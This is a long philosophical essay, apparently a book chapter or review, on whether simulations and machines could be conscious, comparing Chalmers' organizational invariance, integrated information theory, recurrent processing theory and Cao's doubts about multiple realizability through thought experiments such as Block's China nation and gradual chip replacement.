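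This ambiguity does not threaten organizational invariance. Renaming "on" and "off" does not change the number of parts, the number of states or the pattern of dependence between them. Relabeling every register in the computer would not change how the computer relates to the network. The ambiguity would be a problem if consciousness depended on what the symbols stand for, but Chalmers holds that it depends only on the organization.

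The choice of parts is more troubling, because an engineer who knows the design selected four registers out of 117 units and decided to look at them every eight updates. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* distinguishes several relations that people tend to group together as "simulation". A machine externally simulates something if an observer interprets its states as representing that thing. It implements a computation if its states follow the computation's transitions over the whole range of inputs and perturbations. It intrinsically realizes the computation if, in addition, the states are real distinctions in the machine that affect its behavior, rather than groupings an observer has imposed.

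The data registers do well on this test. Whether P′ is on or off affects what the machine does next, and would do so even if no one had designed the machine or ever looked at it. There are 7,413,705 ways to choose four units out of 117, and few are likely to reproduce the network's transitions under interference. The engineer knew which four to choose because she had built them, but they would reproduce the transitions whether or not she had chosen them. The interval of eight updates doesn't depend on her choice either, because the machine's own clock sets it.

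Ordinary computers may move a variable between main memory and the processor's own small, fast memory stores. If each part must have a fixed region, a simulated neuron whose variable moves this way has none. Chalmers could let a part move, as long as the machine itself keeps track of where it is, but he would then have to say which moving patterns count. Without some restriction, arbitrary groupings like those in Putnam's argument could return. Integrated information theory's rules about units are very strict. Chalmers' requirement that parts occupy separate regions is weaker, and it may be too weak for machines that constantly move their data.

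Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must name a relevant intrinsic structure that it lacks. Findlay and colleagues name one, a set of irreducible units with the network's pattern of cause and effect. Whether that structure is relevant to consciousness is still an open question, and people who do not already accept integrated information theory have no obvious reason to think it is.

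### From many chips to one processor

One way to test its relevance is to change the wiring gradually. The test starts with a silicon brain that has one chip for each neuron, connected as the neurons were. Neighbouring chips then begin to share a processor, which keeps a separate stored value for each neuron. The sharing continues until a single very fast processor calculates every neuron's next state. This is the same as the case of the tiny people who double up, except that circuits replace the people and paper. The material is silicon throughout, and the behaviour never changes.

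If integrated information theory is right, the brain at the start could be as conscious as the person it copies, while the brain at the end would consist of fragments with almost no experience. Somewhere in between, the large complex must shrink or break up. This could happen abruptly, because the complex is always the set with the highest φ<sub>s</sub>, and a small change can give a different set the highest value. Chalmers would object that an abrupt change makes a person's whole experience depend on whether two more chips share a processor. If the change is gradual, the person in the middle is in Joe's position, sincerely describing vivid experiences while having faint ones.

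A defender could say that sharing processors damages the person's beliefs as well as their experience, so there is no longer anyone who could be mistaken. That reply is convincing for a lookup table but less so here, because the processor still computes each neuron's effect on the others, and every step in the brain's reasoning has a counterpart in the calculation. The defender would have to explain why a belief needs its own wiring when its effects on the rest of the system don't depend on that wiring.

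## A nation of people wired like a brain

Ned Block's best-known thought experiment changes what a brain's parts are but keeps every connection between them separate, unlike the case in which two chips share a processor. According to Chalmers, Block imagines the people of China organizing themselves like the neurons of a brain, and finds it bizarre to suppose that this would produce a group mind.

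Suppose each citizen has a telephone and a list of numbers. When she receives enough calls within a set interval, she calls everyone on her list, and otherwise she stays silent. Radio links connect some citizens to the eyes, ears and muscles of a body. China has too few people to match a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons. Even without the 69 billion in the cerebellum, which according to *Consciousness* has little to do with experience, 17 billion neurons remain, about twice the number of people on Earth. The nation would also be slow. If a citizen needs a second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond, the nation needs nearly 17 minutes to go through one second of the brain's activity.

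Neither problem matters to Chalmers. He accepts that such a nation, if it existed, would have the experiences of the brain it copies, because his replacement argument works as well with tiny people as with chips. If the people can't fit inside the skull, people of normal size can work outside it by radio. Chalmers does not expect the citizens to share the nation's experience. They would presumably keep their own, so one conscious being would be made up of billions of others.

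### Two people talking

Integrated information theory does not allow this, because its exclusion rule says that only the most irreducible of several overlapping candidates can be conscious. Tononi and Koch use the example of two people in conversation. Each has a complex in her brain, a densely connected set of neurons with a high φ<sub>s</sub>. While they talk, each one's words change the activity in the other's brain, so the two brains together are also irreducible to some degree. But ending the conversation would remove far less cause–effect power than a cut through either brain, so the pair has a much lower φ<sub>s</sub> than either person. The pair overlaps both people because it consists of their neurons, so the two people are conscious but the pair is not.

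Tononi and Koch illustrate this with a toy system of five small complexes that affect one another weakly. On the 2014 version of their measure, each complex scores 0.19 and the whole system scores 0.03. They conclude that there is nothing it is like to be the United States either. The invariance principle has no consequence for the actual United States, which is not organized like a brain, so the two views conflict only over a nation that copies a brain's organization.

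### Citizens as units

The reasoning about conversation also applies to Block's nation if we describe it neuron by neuron. Each citizen's complex is a candidate, and so is the set of all the citizens' neurons. A cut that isolates one citizen removes only the effects of some telephone calls, so the nation should have a far lower φ<sub>s</sub> than any awake citizen. Exclusion therefore rules out experience for the nation and leaves billions of separate subjects.

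Someone who thinks the nation is conscious will reply that its units are citizens, not neurons, and that each citizen is either calling or silent. φ<sub>s</sub> depends only on the probabilities of transitions between states, and at this grain the nation follows the same rules as the brain it copies. If neurons are the units of that brain's complex, and if citizens also count as units, the nation has exactly the same φ<sub>s</sub> as the brain. The citizens' own brains are similar to the copied brain, so their φ<sub>s</sub> values would be close to the nation's, and small differences would decide whether the nation or its citizens are conscious.

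Albantakis and colleagues choose between overlapping candidates by finding the set of units with the highest φ<sub>s</sub> anywhere, counting it as a complex, setting its units aside, and searching again among the rest. If the nation copied an unusually well-integrated brain, it would be picked first, and every citizen would lose consciousness, though they would continue to answer calls. If a few citizens had higher values than the nation, they would be picked first as separate subjects, and the nation would lose one unit for each. The citizens could lose consciousness even though the nation works more slowly than their brains, because exclusion also applies across time scales.

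The theory's rules for larger units prevent this strange result. A unit must have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than any smaller group inside it, and a whole citizen probably does not. Tononi and Boly place a person's main complex mostly in the rear and central cortex and leave out the pathways that run from the senses and to the muscles, because including them would make φ<sub>s</sub> much lower. A citizen who can hear and dial therefore contains a smaller group with a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than her own. Her main complex would meet this requirement by itself, but then her ears, hands and telephone would lie outside every unit. The theory would treat them as fixed background conditions, so no call could carry one citizen's state to another.

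Tononi and Koch do not discuss a nation that matches a brain, so this verdict is inferred from their theory's rules. If it is right, only the brain is conscious, even though the nation matches it citizen for neuron, both in their states and in the rules by which those states change. The difference in consciousness would come from what lies inside the parts, which would contradict organizational invariance at the grain of neurons.

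Oddly, it also implies that the nation could become conscious without behaving any differently if a simple device replaced each citizen, did the same job, and held together as a unit. Tononi and Koch allow something similar for the internet. If each computer sent out a signal when it was on, and the signals it received made it more or less likely to be on, the computers could in principle form a complex with a high Φ. Tononi and Koch add that the internet does not currently work this way.

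### Chips that count as units

The same test applies to the chips that replace Dave's neurons. Suppose each chip contains a small processor that calculates when the neuron would fire. Like the simulating computer, the chip has a clock that its other circuits do not affect, so the chip as a whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero and cannot be a unit. A smaller piece, such as the output circuit, might qualify, but signals from other neurons reach it only through the rest of the chip, which would again count as fixed background.

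A silicon chip could be a unit if its internal parts acted on one another much as a neuron's parts do. Tononi and Koch see no reason why hardware that models the brain directly, rather than through software on a digital computer, could not one day come close to our level of consciousness.

So with neuron-like chips, Dave's complex keeps all its members, and Joe, the subject halfway through the replacement, has the same experience as Dave. With processor chips, the complex loses a member and all its links at each step. If processor chips replace half the neurons at random, only about a quarter of the original links still run directly between neurons, and if they replace nine-tenths, only about one in a hundred does. Signals still travel through the chips, so Joe's behaviour doesn't change, but his complex is smaller and specifies fewer distinctions and relations. His experience would presumably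 be poorer than Dave's, though he would still describe it as rich.

This is the fading that Chalmers finds implausible. The theory also predicts sudden changes. As the direct links thin out, some cluster of the remaining neurons may come to have a higher φ<sub>s</sub> than all of them together. At that step, the single large complex breaks up.

### One subject becomes two

Tononi and Koch predict such a break in an ordinary brain. The corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, connects the two hemispheres. If doctors could gradually weaken the signals in these fibres, at some point the φ<sub>s</sub> of the whole brain would fall below that of each hemisphere, and after a minimal further change, one subject would become two. Tononi and Koch also describe the reverse. If a device linked two people's brains more and more closely, at some point both individual minds would disappear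 and a single new one would replace them.

The number of subjects can change abruptly even if φ<sub>s</sub> changes smoothly. Suppose each hemisphere has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 5, and that of the whole brain falls smoothly from 8. When it drops from 5.1 to 4.9, the number of subjects goes from one to two. In a race, the distance between two runners also changes smoothly, although the lead changes hands at an instant. Tononi and Koch point out that many laws of physics select a maximum or minimum, as the principle of least action does.

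This answers Chalmers' complaint that sudden loss would be arbitrary, since φ<sub>s</sub> determines the point of change. But the loss would still be discontinuous, because the theory identifies an experience with the Φ-structure of the winning set, so when the winner changes, what exists changes too.

The jump may be smaller than it seems. A complex of ten on–off units can have up to 1,023 distinctions, whereas two complexes of five can have at most 31 each, or 62 in total. The other 961 belong to groups that include units from both halves. By the time the halves separate, the connections between them are weak, so many of these distinctions would have low φ values or have already disappeared. The total amount of experience might therefore change much less than the number of subjects. Anyone who thinks there is always a definite number of subjects still needs an exact point at which one becomes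 two.

The harder problem is what the patient would say just after the split. The signals between the hemispheres would be almost the same as just before it, so her reports would be too. Tononi and Koch illustrate the unity of experience with the word HONEYMOON, which we see as one word, not as HONEY and MOON separately. If the patient looks at the middle of the word, HONEY goes to her right hemisphere and MOON to her left, which usually controls speech. She would still say she saw HONEYMOON, although the experience of HONEY might now belong mostly to the other subject. Until the connection weakened enough to change her behaviour, the subject who speaks would be in a mild version of Joe's position.

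With processor chips, the reports never change, so the mismatch is permanent. A sudden loss of experience would spare the theory from Joe's case only if the complex collapsed while it was still nearly complete, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. The theory's defenders therefore probably have to accept both parts of Chalmers' dilemma. Experience would fade while Joe described it as vivid, and then a single replacement might break up what was left. They already accept that an unfolded brain would be wrong about its own experience, so the chips raise no new kind of problem. But Joe still has many working neurons and reasons as well as Dave does, which makes his mistake harder to accept than that of a machine with no experience at all.

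### Can a conscious being have conscious parts?

In his work from 2004 to 2009, Tononi held that a network could not be conscious if it was part of a more integrated one, but could be if it contained a more integrated part. Eric Schwitzgebel argued that, on this view, the United States or some larger system that includes it would be conscious. Tononi later denied consciousness in both cases, a change Schwitzgebel criticizes in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* (2012). In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel argues more generally that materialists who would accept consciousness in oddly built aliens should also accept it in groups whose members are spread out.

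In one of his examples, adapted from another of Block's cases, a tiny conscious creature becomes part of your brain. If the creature is more integrated than your brain as a whole, the rule seems to make you unconscious, although you go on behaving and describing your experiences as before. The search procedure that Albantakis and colleagues later set out gives a milder result. It identifies the creature as the first complex and then finds the rest of your brain, so you lose only what the neurons the creature replaced used to contribute. The objection is stronger if such creatures replace your neurons one after another, because your head would eventually contain a whole nation of them.

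Schwitzgebel also imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the electorate becomes more integrated than any voter. Everyone who voted would then lose consciousness, and this would happen at an exact number of votes. He suggests a time step of one day, with eight million Californians voting on about 25 measures. On the current version of the theory, this election has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero, because the votes affect the count but the count does not affect the votes. If people voted repeatedly after seeing the previous results, φ<sub>s</sub> could be above zero. But all the influence between voters would pass through a few published totals, so φ<sub>s</sub> would probably remain very low.

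These replies leave a more general problem. Whether your brain contains a complex depends on how it compares with every larger system that overlaps it. Suppose you belong to a closely linked network of brains, and engineers strengthen a link between two other members. This could raise the network's φ<sub>s</sub> above yours and end your separate experience, although nothing inside your head had changed. That is awkward for a theory on which experience exists for itself, whatever is going on around it. A defender can reply that the network includes you only if you and it affect each other, so a remote event cannot remove the consciousness of someone with no such ties. This reply limits the problem to people in such networks but does not solve it.

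Tononi and Koch argue for exclusion first from experience. When you see your room, they say, you do not also have a second experience that lacks its colours, or another that takes an hour to unfold. This seems right, but it shows only that your own experience has limits. If your brain were part of a larger subject, you would not notice, just as a citizen of Block's nation would not notice the nation's headache. Tononi and Koch also argue that if a mechanism contributed to two overlapping complexes, we would count the difference it makes more than once. But a company's accounts and those of one of its departments can both include a sale that happened only once.

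Tononi has also appealed to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more entities than we need. Schwitzgebel replies that it is often unclear which entities are unnecessary. For example, physicists who accept protons and electrons do not conclude that hydrogen atoms are superfluous. He also doubts that someone who holds that a photodiode has a little experience can dismiss group consciousness as absurd. In his view, accepting exclusion means giving up the principle that beings similar in behaviour, self-reports, sophistication and evolutionary history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

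Dropping the rule would also have a drawback, because every irreducible set of units would then be a subject. Your brain would contain a vast number of subjects, including your whole complex and that complex without a particular neuron, and nearly all of them would have experiences close to yours. Tononi's earlier rule would remove many of the smaller sets but could still admit many larger ones, such as your complex together with a few neurons just outside it.

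François Kammerer's more selective rule against nested minds may offer a middle course. He proposed it in response to Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that even this rule allows some groups to be conscious, possibly including actual ones. Schwitzgebel's main claim was only that, if materialism is true, some actual or easily arranged groups of people are probably conscious.

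## A recurrent network run on a digital chip

Integrated information theory requires feedback because a network without loops cannot form a complex. Recurrent processing theory also requires feedback, but it has no measure like Φ and no rule that picks out one system among many. Victor Lamme and his colleagues developed it from recordings of the visual cortex, where feedback was easy to identify because later neurons sent signals back to earlier ones. A digital chip can run a network whose equations contain the same loops even though no circuit on the chip corresponds to any one neuron. Whether those loops count as feedback determines whether recurrent processing theory is about computation or physical causal structure.

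### Two stages of seeing

When an image reaches the eye, signals travel through a series of visual areas in the brain. Each neuron in the first area, primary visual cortex (V1), responds to simple features, such as the tilt of a line, in a patch of the visual field about one degree across, roughly the width of your little finger at arm's length. Later areas respond to more complex shapes, including faces. Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema called this first wave of signals the feedforward sweep. *Measuring unconscious cognition* explains that they combined 48 studies of how quickly different areas respond to a sudden image and found that the wave reaches most of the cortex within about 150 milliseconds. Each area has only about 10 milliseconds to pass the signal on, about the gap between two spikes of a neuron, so the front of the wave moves too fast to carry much feedback.

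Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and according to the theory, only this recurrent stage produces visual experience. *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) reviews what the brain can do without this stage. Under anaesthesia, neurons still respond to orientation, colour and motion, and cells in higher areas still signal that a face is present. But the brain loses perceptual organization, which groups distant features into objects and separates a figure from its background. Lamme thinks a cell signalling "face" falls far short of the experience of seeing one, in which the colour, shape, depth and motion all belong to the same thing.

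The main evidence comes from monkeys looking at patterns of short lines. Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques trained to make an eye movement to a square patch whose lines had a different tilt from those around it. Each neuron responds to lines in a small window of the screen, which can contain exactly the same lines whether it lies on the square or on the background. At first the neuron responds equally in both cases, but a little later it fires more strongly if the window lies on the square. Because the lines in the window are the same, the difference must come from neurons that respond to other parts of the screen.

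Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, found that the early response survives anaesthesia but the later difference does not. The later difference also disappears when an awake monkey fails to see the square. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, which describes recordings from the next two visual areas in people, also links the delayed signal to feedback from higher areas. But an anaesthetic changes much more than feedback, and Lamme acknowledges that in practice such experiments mostly establish a correlation, not that a process is necessary and sufficient for experience.

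### Tests of the theory

A second image can also mask the first, making it invisible. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* gives the example of an image that follows another after about 40 milliseconds. The first image still causes a feedforward sweep, but on Lamme's account, the sweep from the second interrupts the first image's feedback. Inattention can also make people miss an image, but Lamme thinks it leaves local feedback in the visual areas largely intact. Masking and inattention are hard to compare, however, because masking usually makes people perform much worse.

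Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, removed this difference. Thirty people watched a rapid stream of red shapes containing two black targets, and said whether each target contained an illusory triangle. People see this triangle when three black discs with missing wedges line up, although its edges aren't drawn. On some trials, a mask made the second target hard to see. On others, the second target came 200 or 300 milliseconds after the first instead of 900, while people were still occupied with the first. The researchers adjusted the mask until people did equally badly in both conditions.

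Noorman and colleagues also trained a computer program to work out from electrical activity at the scalp what was on the screen. Neither the mask nor inattention had much effect on signals about local contrast, which peaked 75 to 95 milliseconds after the target appeared. The mask weakened signals about the triangle at 200 to 250 milliseconds more than inattention did. They treat these signals as a marker of local feedback. The mask and inattention equally weakened a later signal, at 375 to 475 milliseconds, which tracked people's answers.

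This is good evidence that the brain processes an image in stages, and that masking and inattention affect different ones, but it doesn't show which stage produces experience. Inattention left more of the local signal in place, but people were no better at detecting the triangle than when a mask hid it. Lamme can say that they sometimes experienced the triangle but could not access it, while a supporter of global workspace theory can say that there was no experience without the later stage. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that Lamme's answer is hard to test, because if we don't rely on reports, the only evidence that someone had the experience is the feedback itself.

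Some results are less favourable to the theory. In a 2020 experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the brain at earlier or later moments. *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* reports that they expected late pulses to suppress conscious perception, but found that perception also depended critically on early activity. Lamme's supporters can reply that feedback depends on the earlier sweep, so disrupting the sweep disrupts the feedback too. The researchers answer that it is hard to maintain a distinction between processes that merely enable experience and those that constitute it. The supporters' reply is reasonable, but it means that an effect of early pulses could never count against the theory.

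The effects of damage to V1 also support Lamme's theory. Some people with such damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight. According to *The nature of blindsight*, 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in later visual areas still respond after surgeons remove V1 from macaques, because some pathways bypass it. Lamme argues that the feedforward sweep still reaches these areas, but they cannot send feedback to V1. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* disagrees, arguing that the feedforward signal in one layer of V1 already reflects visual experience, and that feedback from higher areas reflects thinking about what we see. It adds that mice have no counterparts of the higher areas that Lamme's theory needs for feedback.

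### Loops in a program and loops in a circuit

Engineers build recurrent networks too. The activity of all the units at one step is a list of numbers, h<sub>t</sub>, and the program computes it from the previous list and the new input, x<sub>t</sub>:

h<sub>t</sub> = f(W h<sub>t−1</sub> + U x<sub>t</sub>)

Here W and U are tables of connection strengths, and f is a simple function applied to each number. The result of each step goes into the next one, so the computation contains a loop, which is called algorithmic recurrence. For physical recurrence, the machine must also have a physical part that does the work of a neuron and receives signals that its own earlier output has influenced, as neurons in the brain often do.

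The simplest kind of unfolding removes the loop from the diagram by giving each step its own layer, with the same W and U in every layer. Signals in the new diagram travel only forwards, but the network still applies the same operation repeatedly to its own results, so researchers often count it as algorithmically recurrent.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) proposes using indicators drawn from neuroscientific theories to assess how likely a system is to be conscious. In the 2023 report that introduced such a list, the first indicator is algorithmic recurrence in the parts of a system that process its inputs. The report leaves out physical recurrence, partly because engineers rarely give each unit of a network its own hardware. Omitting it makes sense for a checklist meant to distinguish present-day systems, but gives no reason to think that algorithmic recurrence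 is all that consciousness requires.

A physical system can also contain a feedback loop that the computation it performs doesn't need. Suppose a wire carries a tenth of an electronic amplifier's output back to be subtracted from the input, and the main circuit multiplies the difference by 100,000. The output V then satisfies V = 100,000 × (input − V/10), so V is about 9.999 times the input. This physical loop keeps the amplifier steady when its components age or warm up, but the amplifier only computes multiplication by ten, which can be done without a loop.

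### Five systems compared

The table applies the distinction to a visual cortex and four machines.

| System | Algorithmic recurrence | Physical recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | Yes | Yes |
| Analogue or neuromorphic circuit with feedback wiring | Yes, if the feedback is part of the computation | Yes |
| Recurrent network on a graphics processor | Yes | Not between parts that each do one neuron's work |
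| The same network unrolled into layers | Usually counted as yes, but open to dispute | No, if each layer has its own circuits |
| Transformer that feeds its output back | Only a shallow loop from one token to the next | Not between parts that each do one neuron's work |

A neuromorphic chip is the closest of these machines to the cortex. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes chips with no central clock, in which each artificial neuron sends a pulse only when its neighbours drive it to. Some components, such as memristors, both store a connection's strength and carry the signal through it. Not every chip called neuromorphic works this way, since one circuit can do the work of many neurons in turn to save space.

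A graphics processor does this on a much larger scale. It has thousands of small arithmetic circuits, and a schedule determines which multiplication each performs next, so a circuit may work on unit 12 of the network now and on unit 4,000 a moment later. The chip contains many physical feedback loops, because a common type of memory cell consists of two small circuits that each keep the other in its current state. These loops are present whatever program the chip runs, so a physical version of recurrent processing theory has to specify which parts must form the loop.

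The memory locations that store the units' values are the obvious candidates. Changing the stored value for unit 12 changes the value for unit 4,000 at a later step, which can in turn affect unit 12. Whether these locations qualify is the same dispute as the one over the four data registers in the simulating computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* doubts that current hardware qualifies, but allows that larger modules of a conventional machine might be physically integrated. The signs of integration would be that interfering with one module changes activity throughout the machine, and that cutting an important link makes the whole collapse instead of just perform worse.

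It also requires the parts to influence one another simultaneously, not through successive steps of feedback. The cortex would fail this test if we took it literally, because signals need several milliseconds to travel between areas, so a neuron always responds to what its neighbours did a little earlier. Unlike a chip, the cortex has billions of separate neurons that influence one another during the same period. But a graphics processor also performs thousands of operations at once, so the difference is partly in how many parts are involved and how long they remain connected.

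The transformer is the network behind most chatbots. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers to choose the next token. No signal returns to an earlier layer during one pass. The transformer isn't an unrolled recurrent network either, because its layers normally have different connection strengths. The chosen token then joins the text, and the network runs again. Information from the last layer reaches the first only through this token, which can carry at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens.

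The program usually also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and later passes read them. These results carry much more information between steps than the tokens alone do, but later passes don't revise them. In Lamme's experiments, by contrast, feedback changes how a V1 neuron responds to lines it is already responding to. *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls the transformer's loop a very shallow form of iteration. It also discusses evidence that many later computations within one pass can use a small set of representations inside such models, with the depth of the network taking the place of time. This evidence strengthens the case that a transformer has something like a global workspace, but sharing representations in this way isn't the feedback that Lamme's theory requires.

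If any loop in a program were enough, a transformer writing a sentence would satisfy the theory, as would a program that repeatedly adds one to a number. The algorithmic version needs a further condition, and Lamme's evidence suggests that the loop must help organize what the system perceives into objects, backgrounds and their spatial relations.

### Does the unrolled network run the same algorithm?

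*From cacophony to hierarchy* holds that a sufficiently deep feedforward network can be algorithmically equivalent to a recurrent one. A computational functionalist should then treat them alike, and only someone who cares about the physical causal structure has reason to distinguish them. This doesn't hold for every feedforward network that matches a recurrent one, because two networks can compute the same function by different methods, just as two sorting procedures can produce the same list. A feedforward network trained separately to give the same answers, with different connection strengths in every layer, need not repeat any operation.

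The claim is more plausible for an unrolled network that uses the same W and U throughout. For any fixed number of steps, it performs the same arithmetic as the original, and each result depends on the same earlier results. If an algorithm is a pattern of operations and dependencies, the two networks run the same one. But algorithms can be defined in other ways, and Campero and colleagues note that people still disagree about when two physical processes carry out the same algorithm.

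On Chalmers' definition, the two networks perform different computations. If the original has 1,000 units and runs for 100 steps, its combinatorial-state automaton has 1,000 parts, many of which affect their own later values. The unrolled network's automaton has 100,000 parts, none of which affects itself. A computational functionalist who accepts this definition can say that the recurrent network is conscious and the unrolled one is not, without mentioning hardware.

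The two switches from earlier show this difference. At each tick, A takes B's previous position and B takes the opposite of A's, and the lamp is lit when A is up. If both start down, the lamp lights at the second and third ticks. To unroll the pair, you build a new A and a new B for every tick, each set by the previous pair. If B is jammed down from the first tick, A never rises in the original and the lamp never lights. In the unrolled version, the jam affects only the first-tick copy of B. The lamp is dark at the second tick but lights at the third and fourth, because the later copies of B still work.

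If you hold B down for one tick and then release it, the original and the unrolled version do exactly the same thing. Only a lasting fault distinguishes them. Someone who thinks the two versions run the same algorithm can reply that a lasting fault changes B's rule, so the fair comparison is to change the rule in every layer, which makes the two agree again.

Denying that the algorithms are the same also has the awkward consequence that a recurrent network's experience on an ordinary chip, if it had any, could depend on whether the program saves old numbers that it never reads again. During training, the program usually keeps the values from every step, because training works backwards through them. Afterwards, it can write each step's values over the previous ones. The arithmetic is the same either way, but if a part must have a fixed region of memory, the network has 1,000 parts when the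 program overwrites its values and many more when it keeps them.

Chalmers could avoid this by letting parts move, as he might for variables that a computer shifts between memory stores. Unit 12 would then be the same part at every step, wherever the program stores its value. But it is hard to see why he would not also have to allow this for a machine with separate circuits for every layer, in which unit 12's role passes from one circuit to the next. That machine would share the recurrent network's organization, although no signal in it ever travels backwards. Whether unrolling preserves functional organization would depend on which movements the rule allows.

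*From cacophony to hierarchy* does not apply its own claim consistently. It introduces recurrent processing theory as a computational theory on which purely feedforward networks would remain unconscious. But if some feedforward networks run the same algorithm as recurrent ones, the computational version should count those networks as recurrent. The two statements are compatible only if "purely feedforward" excludes networks whose layers repeat a single operation.

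### Computational, causal or biological

On the algorithmic reading, recurrent processing theory is a form of computational functionalism, so a program with the right loops, doing the right kind of perceptual organization, would be enough for consciousness on any hardware. Doerig and colleagues assume in their criticism that the theory requires physical feedback, but Lamme has said in personal communication that the weaker, algorithmic reading is also possible.

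The physical reading makes it a causal structure theory. The loops must run between physical parts, but those parts can be silicon instead of neurons. Dave's silicon copy would keep his visual experience, because its chips affect one another as his neurons did. A graphics processor running the same network would not have that experience unless its memory locations count as parts. So organizational invariance can hold at the level of neurons even though running the right program is not enough for consciousness.

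Some of Lamme's arguments suggest a third reading. He has described the difference between the two stages as a "fundamental neural difference" and expects consciousness to depend on a "basic neural mechanism". Feedback in the cortex may recruit particular transmitters and receptors that help change the strength of synapses, and consciousness could depend on these. Ned Block has also treated recurrent processing as a candidate biological theory, on which a conscious state is a kind of brain state rather than a role that other materials could fill. If so, neither Dave's silicon copy nor the graphics processor would see anything unless the chips reproduced the relevant biology.

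Lamme has called for a "neural stance" on consciousness, meaning that evidence about the brain should be able to overrule our ordinary ideas about what we experience. This stance is separate from the biological reading because it is about what should count as evidence. Someone could accept it and still conclude that the loops matter whatever they are made of.

The theory could also be narrower than any of these readings. Lamme's evidence is mostly about vision, and feedback might produce experience only in a brain that already meets other conditions. Block has doubted that a piece of visual cortex kept alive in a dish would have experiences, even if it had the right activity. If he is right, feedback in a machine's visual system would not settle whether the machine was conscious, whichever reading of the theory we adopt.

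### Why experiments on brains cannot choose

When higher visual areas send signals back to V1, the computation contains a loop, and so does the tissue, which is made of living neurons with their usual chemistry. Masking and anaesthesia disrupt all of these together, so if experience also disappears, the result supports the three readings equally. Experiments can still show which feedback matters, such as whether it must come from higher areas or can run sideways within one area. They could also count against the theory on every reading if they showed that people clearly saw a figure when no feedback reached their visual areas.

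To separate the readings, researchers would have to keep the loop in the computation and remove it from the tissue. They might use a visual version of the hearing implant discussed earlier, in which a processor calculates what a patch of cortex would do. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) consider an implant of this kind in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* and point out that the patient would give exactly the same reports as before. They argue against the view that biology matters even when it makes no difference to information processing, but their argument applies equally to the view that physical loops matter in this way.

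Implants already raise the question on a small scale. Klatzmann and Doerig mention a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated his visual cortex through electrodes. We believe he had these experiences because he reported them. If an implant replaced much more of the visual system, a supporter of the physical or biological reading would have to doubt similar reports. An experiment could show that an implant fails to do the neurons' job, because the patient's reports or behaviour would change. But if the implant did the job perfectly, an experiment could not show that the patient had no experience, unless we had some other reason to distrust the patient's reports.

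Like Joe, this patient would describe a vivid scene that she did not experience. Lamme is more willing than Chalmers to separate experience from report, since he thinks people can see things they cannot report, as when an inattentive person lacks access to her experience of a triangle. But the patient with the implant would sincerely report an experience she lacks. Evidence that people have experiences they cannot report does little to make this believable, and the physical reading requires it.

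## Neurons whose function depends on their chemistry

Most of the cases so far assume that a chip could do a neuron's job. Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything made of very different materials could. Multiple realizability is the claim that physically very different systems can have the same kinds of mental state. In 1967, Hilary Putnam thought this overwhelmingly likely, but Cao thinks it much less likely because what a thing does limits what it can be made of.

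Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realizability with single-purpose objects such as mousetraps, which can be wood, metal or plastic. A brain does many things at once and often uses the same parts for several of them. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) reports Cao's view that complex, integrated functions restrict the choice of material more than functions that split into simpler, independent ones.

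### What a neuron's job includes

Neurons do more than add up incoming signals and fire. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and affects cells they have no synapse with. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Neurons also respond to ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's energy, and to adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. Similar molecules are not simply interchangeable. Neurons also have receptors for guanosine, but its effects overlap only partly with those of adenosine.

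ATP also supplies the neuron's energy. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), most of that energy goes to pumps that maintain the differences in sodium and potassium across the neuron's membrane. The neuron needs these differences to fire, so its capacity to fire at any moment depends on its energy supply. A chip running on electricity would have to reproduce ATP's effects as both an energy source and a signal by other means.

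Neurons also change internally as they work, and Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output because they alter how it responds later. If a neuron fires in response to three identical pulses, then adapts and ignores the fourth, a chip that matches only the first three responses does not match its function. Cao allows that learning may not matter for what a brain does within a few hundred milliseconds, but adaptation may matter even then.

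She illustrates her conclusion with colour. Being green is not part of what a brain does, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. The laws of nature would then rule out a green functional copy. Her doubts are about copying the whole brain, and she is agnostic or even optimistic about copying narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions.

### Why the invariance principle survives

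Cao says that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, because she asks only which materials can have a brain's organization, not what a system with that organization would experience. Chalmers made the same distinction in 1995. He says that if silicon could not do even a neuron's local job, there would be no silicon isomorphs, and silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. He gives a similar reply to Searle's suggestion that the replacement chips might slowly paralyse the patient, since a paralysed patient no longer has the original organization.

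So the principle could be true even if no silicon system ever satisfied its condition. It would still apply to living brains as their molecules change. Chalmers adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept invariance for those and reject it for others. But in that case the principle would not support machine consciousness, because the argument for machine consciousness also needs the premise that a machine can share a brain's organization.

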